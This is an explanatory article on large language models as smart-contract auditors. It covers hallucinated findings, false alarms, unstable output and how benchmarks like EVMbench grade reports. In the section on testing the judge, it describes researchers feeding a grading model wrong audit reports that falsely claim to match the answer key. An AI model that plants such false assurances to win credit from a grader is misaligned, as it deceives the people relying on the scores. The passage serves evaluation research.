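# How Reliable Are Large Language Models as Smart-Contract Auditors? Invented Findings, False Alarms and Unstable Results

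## What does a language model do when it audits a smart contract, and how can it fail?

Smart-contract auditing is the search for security flaws in programs that hold money on a blockchain. Specialists have long done most of it by hand, with some help from automatic scanners. Since about 2023, auditors and developers have also tried large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next. The models find real flaws, some serious, but they also report flaws that do not exist, raise alarms over safe code, and give different answers when run twice on the same files.

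### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in sync. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds and moves assets by its own rules. Most of the contracts that researchers have tested language models on run on Ethereum or compatible chains and are written in Solidity, a programming language. Anyone can send a transaction that calls one of a contract's public functions, with or without money attached, and every computer on the network computes the same result. Exchanges, lending markets and similar services that run on smart contracts make up decentralised finance, or DeFi. Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, put the assets under DeFi contracts at more than $123.6 billion.

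Reentrancy, a classic flaw, shows how small a mistake can be. Suppose a savings contract has a withdrawal function that looks up the caller's balance, sends that amount, and then sets the balance to zero. If the caller is itself a contract, receiving the money triggers its code, which can call the withdrawal function again before the first call sets the balance to zero. The balance still shows the full deposit, so the contract pays a second time, and a third. Developers prevent this by setting the balance to zero before sending the money, or by adding a lock that rejects new calls while an earlier one is still running.

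According to Ethereum's developer guide, *Smart contract security*, nobody can normally change a smart contract's deployed code to patch a flaw, and stolen assets are mostly irrecoverable. Some teams plan for flaws with safeguards such as an emergency stop, or a fixed "proxy" contract that forwards every call to a second contract, which the team can replace. White, in *Assume it's cooked*, reported in December 2026 that researchers at the Ethereum Foundation had warned of a weakness in the cryptography beneath Tornado Cash, a privacy tool then holding about $491 million. Because its contracts cannot change, the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money.

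Theft can also be fast. One attack on the exchange Balancer took under 30 minutes, according to Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*.

### What a human audit delivers

A team that wants a review before launch can hire a firm or run a contest, in which independent auditors compete to find flaws within a set period. Hu and colleagues give typical prices of about $2,500 for 1,000 lines of code and $70,000 to $150,000 or more for a mid-sized DeFi project.

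An audit produces a written report. A fair example, published by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) in July 2026, opens with the scope, which was nine files in one version of one code repository. It then sets out the trust assumptions, which state who the auditors assumed was honest and what damage each of those people could do if they were not. The findings come next. A finding is one vulnerability as an auditor reports it, with a location, a cause and a claimed consequence. Over ten days in June, the auditors reported 28 findings, of which seven were of medium severity, nine were low and 12 were minor notes on matters such as misspelt names. In one of the medium findings, the contract used the price of a bitcoin-linked token in bitcoin instead of dollars, so it valued a token worth roughly $106,000 at about $1.03. The developers fixed that, but they left another medium finding alone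 because they assumed callers would always use the affected function safely.

Severity levels rank findings by the harm they could do. *Severity classifications*, from the contest platform Code4rena, rates a finding as high if an attacker can steal or destroy assets, directly or along a realistic path. Medium findings threaten a protocol's function or availability, or could leak value under stated outside conditions. Almost everything else is low. Many firms add a critical level above high for flaws that give an attacker all the funds or control of the system.

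In *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the audit firm Trail of Bits describes its reviews of Balancer's code before the theft. In October 2021, its auditors reported the rounding problem in a related part of the code, but they could not establish whether anyone could exploit it and marked it as being of "undetermined severity". In September 2022, they reviewed the pools that attackers later emptied, but the mathematical library that contained the flaw was out of scope. Good auditors can therefore find a bug and still not stop a theft, which helps explain why people want a cheap auditor that can look at everything, and look again whenever the code or the threat changes.

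### From one prompt to an "audit factory"

*Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits* describes a serious early attempt by Trail of Bits to build a language-model auditor. Over four months ending in March 2023, the company's staff ran a project named Toucan, which put chains of questions about Solidity code to Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. The team first hoped the model would catch high-level problems that ordinary scanners cannot, then that it would at least weed out the scanners' false alarms, but it did neither. On seven tiny programs, a carefully tuned prompt about who could take ownership of a contract gave the right answer six times. On eight larger ones, the same prompt produced 15 findings, four of them false, including some the team called "complete hallucinations". A test for arithmetic overflow also did worse on larger code, with one false alarm across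 11 small examples but six false findings out of 12 on five larger contracts. The model tended to answer yes, and its answers could change from one run to the next. GPT-4, which came out days before the team published, seemed only a modest improvement. The samples are small, and Trail of Bits said the trial fell short of scientific rigour, but it already showed the invented findings, false alarms and unstable results that concern auditors now.

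Models have improved a lot since then. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, published in 2026, the firm's chief executive, Guido, wrote that AI makes the initial discovery of about 20% of the bugs it reports to clients, and that a human auditor validates every one. This is the company's own figure about its work. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit*, published in November 2026, gives a more controlled comparison, though he works for Dedaub, which also sells audits. He gave AI systems the code from old Dedaub audits without the reports. On six Solidity projects with 22 serious bugs in total, a plain model with a short prompt found 23% of the bugs in June 2026, and the same setup found 45% with newer models that autumn.

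Mansouri's test covered the range of methods now in use. The simplest is to give a general-purpose model the code and ask it, in a single prompt, to look for vulnerabilities. This is cheap, at about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines in his test. But if the user just pastes files into a chat window, the model has only those files, and a contract's safety often depends on code elsewhere.

An agent avoids this problem by fetching code itself. It is a language model that works in steps, with tools, instructions and memory supplied by the surrounding software, called the scaffold. The model requests a file, the scaffold returns the contents, and the model chooses what to request next. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traced this process across seven combinations of model and scaffold and found largely the same order of work in each. The agent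 reads its instructions, explores the directories, checks the project's introductory notes, analyses the code, searches and tests, and then writes its report. Users can also give it "skills", folders of written guidance such as checklists, lists of known vulnerability types and report templates. Some skills also direct the agent to run a conventional scanner, most often Slither, which checks code against fixed rules without executing it.

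The most elaborate approach is a pipeline, which Mansouri calls an "audit factory". Its designers decide the order of work in advance and use the model many times. Hu and colleagues' Heimdallr, for example, first uses Slither to map which functions call one another and which ones read data that others write. A clustering algorithm then splits the map into groups of closely connected functions, so that the model sees related code together even when it is in different files. The model works through each group and proposes possible vulnerabilities. A validation stage then tries to refute each proposal by looking for safeguards elsewhere in the project and checking whether an attacker could realistically do what the proposal requires. Other pipelines run several searches in parallel and try to prove each proposed vulnerability.

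Purpose-built systems still find more bugs than a plain model, but their advantage has shrunk. In Mansouri's autumn run, the best one found 60% of the serious Solidity bugs, and the plain model found 45%. There were 22 bugs in all, so the difference is only a few, and he had re-run the heaviest pipeline on just four of the six projects. That pipeline cost about $756 per 10,000 lines.

### Invented findings, false alarms and unstable results

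Any of these auditors can be wrong in several ways. The invented examples below illustrate these errors using the savings contract from earlier.

A **hallucinated finding** is based on a false claim. For example, the auditor might report that anyone can empty the savings contract by calling its `emergencyDrain` function, and describe the attack in confident detail, when the contract has no such function. The false claim can also be subtler, such as a Solidity rule that does not exist or a behaviour that an external contract does not have.

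**Over-flagging** is reporting a vulnerability in code that exists but is safe, because the auditor missed or misjudged a safeguard. For example, an auditor might correctly observe that a withdrawal function sends money before it sets the balance to zero, and report that this allows reentrancy. But the function has a working lock, so a reentrant call fails.

Both kinds are false positives, findings that describe no real vulnerability, and the boundary between them is not sharp. An auditor who overlooks a lock in another file has over-flagged, while one who claims the lock has a defect it does not have is closer to hallucination. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds take different amounts of work to dismiss. A text search is enough to dismiss the `emergencyDrain` finding in seconds, but someone has to understand the lock to dismiss the one about the withdrawal function.

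**Unstable output** means that repeated audits of unchanged code yield different findings. On Monday the auditor reports a rounding error in the savings contract's interest calculation. On Tuesday, with the same model, instructions and files, it omits the rounding error and reports a missing check on a price feed. One, both or neither of these findings may be real, so instability alone doesn't show whether a finding is true, but it does make a single report a poor guide to what the auditor can find. Hu and colleagues list instability among the basic problems of putting contracts straight into a chat model. Few tests measure it. Mansouri, for example, ran each of his agents once and lists this as a limitation of his study.

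A missed bug is a real flaw, in this case in the savings contract, that the report does not mention. Nobody wastes time investigating it, but a thief later exploits it. Missed bugs overlap with instability, because a flaw that the model reports in one run but not in another is a missed bug in the run that omits it. But a model can also miss bugs without being unstable, by overlooking the same flaw every time.

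### Counting the errors

Three measures distinguish these errors. Suppose an auditor examines 100 functions, 10 vulnerable and 90 safe, and flags 27 of the 100.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of known vulnerabilities that the auditor reports, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 9 of 27, or 33%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%.

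So this auditor catches nearly every vulnerable function, but two out of three of its alarms are false. Both are possible because recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it flags, while precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. An auditor that flagged all 100 functions would have 100% recall and 10% precision, and would be useless.

Some papers use "false positive rate" to mean the share of reports that are false, which is one minus precision. In the table, that share is 67%, while the standard false positive rate, the share of safe items wrongly flagged, is 20% for the same auditor. Calculating the standard rate requires a count of safe items. A test built from labelled functions provides one, but an open-ended audit of a whole repository does not, because there is no natural number of places where the auditor could have raised a false alarm but didn't. Studies of whole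 audits therefore generally report recall and precision.

Gao and colleagues' results show the same lopsided pattern in practice. They used EVMbench, a test from OpenAI and two partners that contains 120 known vulnerabilities from 40 past audits. GPT-5.5, working as an agent without added skills, found 79 of them, a recall of 66%. It submitted 274 findings in total, so its precision against the answer key was 29%. Some of the other 195 may be real flaws that the key omits, but someone would still have had to read them all. The test's detection score doesn't account for that work. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that it measures only recall, so reporting too much doesn't lower an auditor's score.

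## How can anyone tell whether a reported vulnerability is false?

The usual way to grade an AI auditor is to run it on code that human experts have already audited and compare its findings with theirs. A finding that matches one of theirs counts as correct. The rest are harder to judge. GPT-5.5, for example, produced 195 findings that matched nothing in EVMbench's answer key. Many are probably false, but some may be real flaws that the auditors missed, or that they reported but the people who built the test left out of the key as not serious enough. Others may repeat a correct finding in different words.

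Checking the code settles many of these cases, but not all. In 2021, specialists from Trail of Bits noticed a rounding problem in Balancer's code but could not establish whether anyone could exploit it. Reading code is also slow, and Gao and colleagues collected more than 4,000 findings in one study. Researchers therefore compare findings with a list of known vulnerabilities, so their figures are only as reliable as the list and the comparison.

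### How EVMbench grades a report

OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It contains 40 code repositories from past audits and a list of serious vulnerabilities in them, all of which would supposedly let an attacker take funds. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives the number of vulnerabilities as 117, but most people who have since used the test work with 120, and Peng and colleagues note that two versions of the benchmark's paper give slightly different figures. Most of the vulnerabilities come from Code4rena contests, and several come from a security review of Tempo, a blockchain built for payments.

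EVMbench has three parts, in which agents find flaws, repair them, or exploit them on a private test chain. A program can grade the exploits by checking whether money has moved. The agents' reports of flaws are harder to grade because they are written in ordinary prose, so EVMbench uses a second language model to judge them.

The agent works in a sealed environment without internet access. It is told to look only for flaws that could cause a loss of funds, and it writes one report in a single run. GPT-5 then checks the report for each known vulnerability on the list, one at a time. For each check, it reads the whole report and a human-written description of the vulnerability, then answers yes or no to whether the report contains it.

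According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), two descriptions match only if they describe the same underlying flaw in the same code path, and the same fix would remove both. Wording matters much less. (Nethermind sells AuditAgent, an AI audit tool that it has run on the benchmark.) If the list includes a reentrancy flaw in a savings contract's withdrawal function, an agent earns credit for explaining how a caller can withdraw twice before the balance changes, even if it never uses the word "reentrancy". An agent that reports a missing lock on the deposit function doesn't, because that is different code.

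The detection score measures only recall, so invented findings don't lower it. They also don't lower a companion score, which weights each vulnerability by its prize money. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and writes that it has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's extra findings are false or are real flaws that the humans missed.

Another weakness of EVMbench is the age of its code. Peng and colleagues count about 36 of the 40 repositories as dating from before August 2025, and the audit reports are public, so newer models may have seen the answers during training. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. Peng and colleagues have no direct evidence that models memorised the reports, but if models did, both recall and the share of findings that match the answer key would be higher on EVMbench than on new code.

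### Testing the judge

A language model does the grading, so its mistakes affect every detection score. Peng and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the security firm BlockSec, measured how often such mistakes occur. They had GPT-5 rewrite the correct audit reports in three ways. Some rewrites changed small details but still identified the right vulnerabilities, so the judge should accept them. Others changed the findings enough to make them wrong. The rest were also wrong but opened by claiming that their findings matched the answer key, to test whether the judge would accept the claim without checking it. Three models then judged 120 cases of each type.

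| Judge | Correct reports with small changes: accepted | Wrong reports: accepted | Wrong reports with a false assurance: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 | 1 | 1 |

All three judges wrongly accepted the same case, but Peng and colleagues think the test was at fault because the "wrong" version was still very close to the real vulnerability. The judges therefore did well, and the two newer models did slightly better than the one EVMbench uses.

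These were fairly easy cases, though. GPT-5 wrote them to be either nearly right or clearly wrong, while real agents' reports often fall in between, for example by identifying the right function but the wrong cause. The test also measures only how well the judge matches reports to the answer key. If the key contains a mistake, even a judge that matches perfectly will credit an agent for repeating it.

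### When the answer key is wrong

Twelve days after EVMbench came out, OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of part of the benchmark's answer key. It covered only audits from after August 2025, which the models of the time were unlikely to have seen in training. If Peng and colleagues' count is right, that was only about four of the 40 repositories. OpenZeppelin rejected four entries that the benchmark rated as high severity because, according to its researchers, the attacks they describe do not work.

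One of the four entries involves a payment channel. A customer deposits money and then signs a series of vouchers, each for the total owed so far. When the channel closes, the contract pays the amount on the last voucher and subtracts it from the deposit to calculate the refund. Suppose the deposit is 100 tokens and someone presents a voucher for 150. The subtraction gives −50, but the contract stores amounts in a format that cannot hold negative numbers. In versions of Solidity before 0.8, the result would wrap around to the top of the range, like an old mileage counter turned back past zero, and the contract would calculate a refund with 78 digits. The attack described in the answer key relies on this wraparound to drain the channel.

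Since version 0.8, however, Solidity has checked such subtractions by default and cancelled the whole transaction if the result would fall below zero. This contract requires version 0.8.20 or later, so the attack fails. The entry relies on a language rule that does not apply, so it would be a hallucinated finding if a model had reported it. EVMbench gives agents a point for reporting this entry, so an agent that correctly rules out the attack loses that point.

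The same check rules out another of the four, a supposed reentrancy flaw in a function that lets investors cash in their share of a pool. Like the unsafe savings contract, the function pays out before it updates the investor's balance. But the savings contract set the balance to zero, which it could do repeatedly without an error, while the pool subtracts the amount cashed in. If someone with 10 shares uses nested calls to cash them in three times, the contract has to subtract 30 from 10, so the transaction fails and all three payments are undone. Whoever reported the flaw apparently recognised the pattern and didn't check further.

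In the third entry, an attacker tries to reuse a signed voucher on a different Tempo network, but this fails because each signature is tied to one chain. In the fourth, an attacker tries to cancel an order twice to get two refunds, but the second cancellation fails because the first clears a field it needs.

OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing AI security tools, so it had an interest in finding fault, but its objections are specific enough for anyone to check against the code. Its diagnosis, which blames the uneven quality of public vulnerability data and warns against relying on contest findings alone, is weaker. All four entries come from Tempo code, and Yukseloglu (2026), in *EVMbench*, Paradigm's announcement of the benchmark, distinguishes the findings of open audits from "custom tasks from unreleased contracts". The review is therefore weak evidence about the contest findings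 that make up most of the answer key, though they may well contain errors too. *TxBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that spot attacks in blockchain transactions, cites earlier research in which labels extracted from bug and security records were often wrong.

OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec do not appear to have publicly answered OpenZeppelin. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), a news report on Peng and colleagues' criticisms of the benchmark, also quotes no reply from the three companies.

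### Measured precision as a lower bound

Omissions from the answer key and false entries in it distort measured precision in opposite directions. If every entry is real but the key is incomplete, every finding that matches the key is correct, and some that don't match may be correct too. True precision can therefore be higher than measured precision, but not lower.

GPT-5.5 reported 274 findings, of which 79 were matches. If *r* of the other 195 are real, its true precision is (79 + *r*) / 274, which could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

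| Real flaws among the 195 | Correct findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 29% |
| 20 | 99 | 36% |
| 58 | 137 | 50% |
| 98 | 177 | 65% |
| 195 | 274 | 100% |

An auditor with a reported precision of 29% could be wrong most of the time, or it could be right half the time if about three in ten of its unmatched findings are real. Its precision would reach 90% only if 168 of the 195 unmatched findings were real, which is hard to believe for code that contestants had already searched for prize money. Ruling that out would still require someone to examine the findings.

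An expert can check a random sample instead of all 195. If 10 of 40 sampled reports are real, that suggests about 49 real flaws among the 195, and a precision of about 47%. With such a small sample, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 57%, but that range is much narrower than 29% to 100%.

False entries in the key have the opposite effect, because a report that matches one counts as correct when it isn't. If GPT-5.5 had reported all four of the entries that OpenZeppelin rejected, its real matches would drop to 75 and the lower bound to 27%. The judge's mistakes matter even less. Gao and colleagues kept EVMbench's default settings, and if the judge, GPT-5, accepted wrong reports at the same rate as in Peng and colleagues' test, it would have credited the agent with about one vulnerability that the agent had missed. The unchecked parts of the key may contain more false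 entries, but the main uncertainty is still about the 195.

Gao and colleagues use the same 79 for recall and precision, so 79 is the number of vulnerabilities found. If the agent described one vulnerability in two findings, the second would lower the agent's precision even though it is not false.

Precision measured against an answer key of human experts' findings is only a lower bound, so it is a poor basis for comparing auditors. Two auditors could both score 30% even if one invented the rest of its findings and the other found a dozen real flaws that the experts missed. The more such flaws an auditor finds, the more its score understates its precision.

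### Better lists and clean contracts

Researchers can make sure that every flaw in an answer key is real by using only flaws that thieves have already exploited. Peng and colleagues did this with 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models they tested to have learned about them in training. But their key lists only one flaw per project, so it can't be used to judge anything else that an agent reports.

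ScaBench, an open-source benchmark, addresses the omissions instead by including vulnerabilities of all severities. Its 2025 dataset lists 555 vulnerabilities in 31 projects from the contest platforms Code4rena, Cantina and Sherlock. Only 114 are high or critical. If the answer key included only those, as EVMbench's does, an agent that found any of the other 441 would seem to have raised a false alarm. EVMbench reduces this problem by telling agents to report only flaws that lead to a loss of funds, but an agent can easily misjudge how serious a flaw is.

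ScaBench grades findings with a method that Nethermind developed for its own tool and then published. A language model compares the auditor's findings with each known vulnerability. An exact match identifies the right contract, the right function, the core problem and its consequences. A partial match gets everything right except the consequences. For example, an auditor might notice that the savings contract sends money before it updates the balance, but warn only that its records could be briefly out of date, when a thief could empty the contract. Nethermind doesn't count this as a hit, but records it separately because a developer who looked into the warning would probably discover the real danger. Any other finding counts as a false positive unless it is an informational note or advice on good practice. Because the model's answers can vary, the method asks it twice and uses a third answer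 to break ties.

Counting partial matches as correct can raise an auditor's measured precision considerably. Suppose an auditor submits 50 findings, of which 10 match exactly, five match partially and 35 match nothing. Its precision is 20% if only exact matches count and 30% if partial ones do too. Either figure is valid, but comparing two tools means little unless both are scored by the same rule.

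Even a complete list of what the contestants found can omit real flaws in the code. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) acknowledges that the method will mark some valid findings as false because the original reports lack them. Precision measured on ScaBench is therefore also a lower bound on true precision, though probably a closer one. ScaBench's curation script also drops projects with fewer than five known vulnerabilities, so the benchmark can't show how an auditor behaves when there is little to find.

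Gulamov's *CTFBench* tests auditors on two sets of contracts. Each contract in the first set contains one flaw that he planted, and an auditor's detection rate is the share of these flaws it finds. The second set is meant to contain no flaws, so every alarm there counts as false. Gulamov divides the number of these alarms by the number of lines of code to get an "overreporting index". An auditor that raises 20 alarms over 2,000 lines of clean code has an index of 0.01, or one false alarm per 100 lines. Another language model, DeepSeek R1, judges each report and counts the alarms. It does this three times and averages the results, which evens out its own inconsistency but not the auditor's.

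Precision on a contest key penalises an auditor for finding real flaws that humans missed, but the index does not, provided that the clean contracts really are clean. Gulamov describes them as guaranteed to have no vulnerabilities but does not explain how he established this, and the mistakes in EVMbench's key suggest that such judgements can be wrong. It is easier to be sure that a simple contract is clean, but simple contracts are less like the projects that people pay to have audited. If the rate of one false alarm per 100 lines held for a 10,000-line project, its developers would read 100 false findings. The rate might well be higher, since results on the overflow test in Trail of Bits' early trial were much worse for larger contracts.

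## How much of what these auditors report is wrong?

Usually, more than half of the findings are wrong if the auditor is a general-purpose model that reports everything it suspects. But the share ranges from under half to nearly all, and much of that variation comes from how testers set up the evaluation.

Early tests treated auditing as classification: researchers asked a model whether a contract had a particular type of flaw and counted the wrong answers. Recent tests are closer to real use. An agent audits a whole project and writes its own list of findings, and the testers work out how many are real. Both kinds of test can measure precision, but only the classification tests also give a false positive rate.

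### Yes-or-no questions in 2023

David, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?*, tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude on 52 DeFi contracts that thieves had attacked, with losses of about $956 million. The researchers sorted the flaws behind these attacks into 38 types, such as reentrancy and manipulation of price feeds. For every contract, they gave each model the code and the definition of one flaw type at a time, and asked whether the contract had that flaw. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning first.

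The contracts had 73 labelled flaws, so the two models could score 146 hits between them. They scored 58, or 40%. They also answered yes 1,318 times when the correct answer was no, so only about 4% of their yes answers were right. A coin flip would have had about the same precision, because the correct answer was no for 96% of the questions. Both models did barely better than chance, so a yes from either gave an auditor almost no information. GPT-4 answered yes for 44% of the flaws that were present and 40% of those that were absent. For Claude, the figures were 36% and 31%.

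David and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts may contain flaws beyond the ones that thieves used, and that the models' training data may have included reports of the attacks. They therefore also wrote five small contracts, which they hoped were secure, and planted flaws in them. With 15 flaws in each contract, GPT-4 said yes 96 times and was right 59 times, a precision of 61%. With two flaws in each, it said yes 40 times and was right twice, a precision of 5%. False alarms hardly changed, going from 37 to 38. GPT-4 also missed more of the flaws in the second case, but even if it had still caught 79% of them, its precision would have dropped to about 17% because there were fewer flaws to find.

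*When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) used 142 short contracts from SmartBugs Curated, a public collection in which every contract has a labelled flaw. One prompt listed nine types of flaw and asked the model to check the contract for them. A second prompt turned the model's answer into nine yes-or-no verdicts. A contract counted as safe for a given type if it lacked that flaw, even if it had others.

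GPT-4 caught 88% of the flaws, but its precision was only 23%, averaged over the nine types. GPT-3.5 had a recall of 51% and a precision of 20%. GPT-4o, a newer model added in a later revision, had a recall of 84% and a precision of 20%. Chen and colleagues also ran 14 conventional tools on the same contracts. On a score that combines precision and recall, ChatGPT did slightly better than all the tools on four of seven types of flaw and worse than the best tool on the other three.

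### The same test on other models

The models in both studies are now several generations old. In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (October 2026), Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci repeated Chen and colleagues' test with the same version of GPT-4, the same contracts and the same prompts. They got almost the same result, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 24%. They also calculated the false positive rate and found that GPT-4 wrongly reported a given flaw in 36% of the contracts that lacked it.

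The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the type of flaw, and a lower rate did not always mean higher precision. GPT-4 wrongly reported unchecked calls, where a contract sends money or calls another contract and ignores a failure, in 58% of the contracts without that flaw, yet its precision was 49%. For short-address flaws, which involve badly padded input, it raised a false alarm on only 9% of the contracts, but its precision was 6%. More than a third of the contracts in the collection have unchecked calls and almost none have the short-address flaw, so nearly every short-address alarm had to be false, even though such alarms were rare.

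Iuliano and colleagues then gave the same task to four smaller models with different internal designs. Gemma 3, like GPT-4, is a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are mixtures of experts, which select only some of their parameters for each piece. RWKV-7 is similar to a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a compressed running memory of it.

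| Model | Design | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Dense Transformer | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Dense Transformer | 83% | 55% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Mixture of experts | 75% | 33% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | Mixture of experts | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| RWKV-7 14B | Recurrent | 30% | 15% | 19% |

Not every model had the high recall that Chen and colleagues found. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about 70% of the flaws. The low precision did hold for all five models, at between 15% and 24%, because these two also raised fewer correct alarms, in about the same proportion.

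The researchers scored each model by subtracting its false positive rate from its recall, a measure called Youden's J. It is 0 for an auditor that flags safe and vulnerable contracts equally often and 1 for a perfect one. GPT-4 scored 0.54, Qwen 0.42, Gemma 0.28, RWKV-7 0.15 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 0.10. A model's design doesn't predict its score, since the two mixture-of-experts models scored far apart. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of design. The researchers left out models that reason at length before they answer, as the strongest current models do, so the results are a poor guide to those.

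### Safe twins of vulnerable contracts

A contract in SmartBugs that counts as safe from reentrancy still has some other flaw, which makes it an odd example of safe code. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) avoids this problem with 88 pairs of nearly identical contracts, one with a particular defect and one without it. A pair based on the savings contract, for instance, would have one version that sends the money before setting the balance to zero and another that sets the balance to zero first. A good auditor would report reentrancy only in the first version, while an auditor that merely recognises the general look of a withdrawal function would report it in both.

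The researchers tested 15 models in May 2026 with a simple prompt that asked for a thorough security analysis. A program then checked whether each report mentioned the defect that distinguishes the pair. They first ran the test on the original files, whose function names often give the defect away, as a withdrawal function called `reentrancyBug` would. They then renamed the contracts, functions and variables, so that the models had to rely on the code, and ran the test again. They changed nothing else, so any difference in the results comes from the names.

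| Model | Recall, original names | False positive rate, original names | Recall, neutral names | False positive rate, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 68% | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 64% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 55% | 17% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69% | 38% | 38% | 35% |
| Devstral | 57% | 40% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3 30B (instruct) | 60% | 51% | 28% | 29% |

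When the contracts used neutral names that didn't hint at the defect, recall fell for every model, while false alarms changed less consistently. With these names, DeepSeek Chat reported the defect in 34 of the 88 vulnerable contracts and in 31 of the 88 safe ones. Qwen3 30B reported it slightly more often in safe contracts than in vulnerable ones. Even the best models in this experiment performed close to chance.

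These results may not apply to the best auditors, because Susan and colleagues excluded models that cost more than $5 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), including flagships such as Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the defects also involve only waste or style, such as dead code and needlessly expensive loops, and a security auditor might reasonably leave them out. Those omissions lower recall, but they don't explain why a model flags the twin without the defect almost as often as the one with it.

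However, the test understates over-flagging in one respect, because it counts only findings about the defect in question. With neutral names, Grok 4.1 Fast produced 822 findings on the 176 files, nearly five per file, but it reported the relevant defect in only 62 files. Most of the other findings had no effect on its score.

*Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (October 2026) reports a small experiment that counted every alarm. A language model read 40 altered versions of 20 contracts, each version containing a planted mistake. It caught 65% of the mistakes, where a catch meant flagging the altered function in the altered version but not in the original. It also flagged something in 80% of the original contracts. Some of those may have had real flaws, since nobody had certified that they were free of them, but few developers would find an auditor useful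 if it flagged that many contracts.

### Early results from open-ended audits

Firms that use AI in their own audits have rougher estimates, but from real projects. SRLabs' *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) estimates that around 80% of the security firm's AI findings were false, and says that these sounded plausible at first. It does not explain how the firm counted them. SRLabs audits blockchain platforms and other software as well as smart contracts, and it ran the tools only after its own experts had finished, to check for anything they had missed. The tools found a handful of real problems that the experts had missed, some of them severe, but they also missed most of the critical flaws that the experts had found.

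Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* describes a more controlled test, though on just one codebase. In February 2026, Sherlock, which runs audit contests and sells an AI auditor, ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own tool on a marketplace for digital collectibles and a related bridge between blockchains. A security researcher who had not worked on the tool judged every finding directly, so a real flaw could count even if the original audit had missed it.

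| Auditor | Findings | Judged valid | Judged invalid | Informational only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Sherlock AI 2.2 | 38 | 21 | 17 | 0 |

Sherlock credits GPT-5.2 with four valid findings out of eight reported, a precision of 50%. But one of the four was an informational note, which Sherlock did not count as valid for Claude, and another was a duplicate. GPT-5.2 therefore found two distinct vulnerabilities.

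The prompt may also have put the two general-purpose models at a disadvantage. It asked for 8 to 20 findings, so a model with high confidence in only three would have had to add weaker ones or return fewer than requested. GPT-5.2 returned eight, the minimum. Sherlock's tool ran its own standard process instead of this prompt. The reviewer also rejected some of Claude's findings because they were too terse to show how an attack would work. A developer could reasonably ignore such findings, but the code might still be vulnerable. Sherlock sells its tool and ran this test itself, and 45% of the tool's findings were still invalid.

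Contest organisers have also judged AI findings. In *SPECA*, a case study of an agent that checks software against its written specification, they accepted 17 of 54 submissions, or 31%. The contest covered the client software that runs the Ethereum network, which is larger and more intricate than a typical smart contract.

### Precision on EVMbench

The largest set of open-ended results comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran seven combinations of model and scaffold on EVMbench's 40 repositories. Each combination ran once without skills and once with access to 83 audit skills the researchers had collected, which the agents could choose whether to use. The table gives the number of findings that matched the answer key, the total number of findings, and the resulting precision.

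| Model and scaffold | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 79 of 274 (29%) | 97 of 293 (33%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity | 47 of 170 (28%) | 50 of 189 (26%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62 of 308 (20%) | 64 of 340 (19%) |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 36 of 298 (12%) | 41 of 316 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex | 34 of 290 (12%) | 32 of 274 (12%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 32 of 314 (10%) | 29 of 317 (9%) |
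| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 34 of 387 (9%) | 31 of 365 (8%) |

Across all 14 runs, 668 of 4,135 findings (16%) matched the answer key. These figures are lower bounds on the correct findings, since some unmatched findings may be real flaws missing from the key. Someone using GPT-5.5 with skills would read about three findings for each one that matched, and someone using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode would read about twelve.

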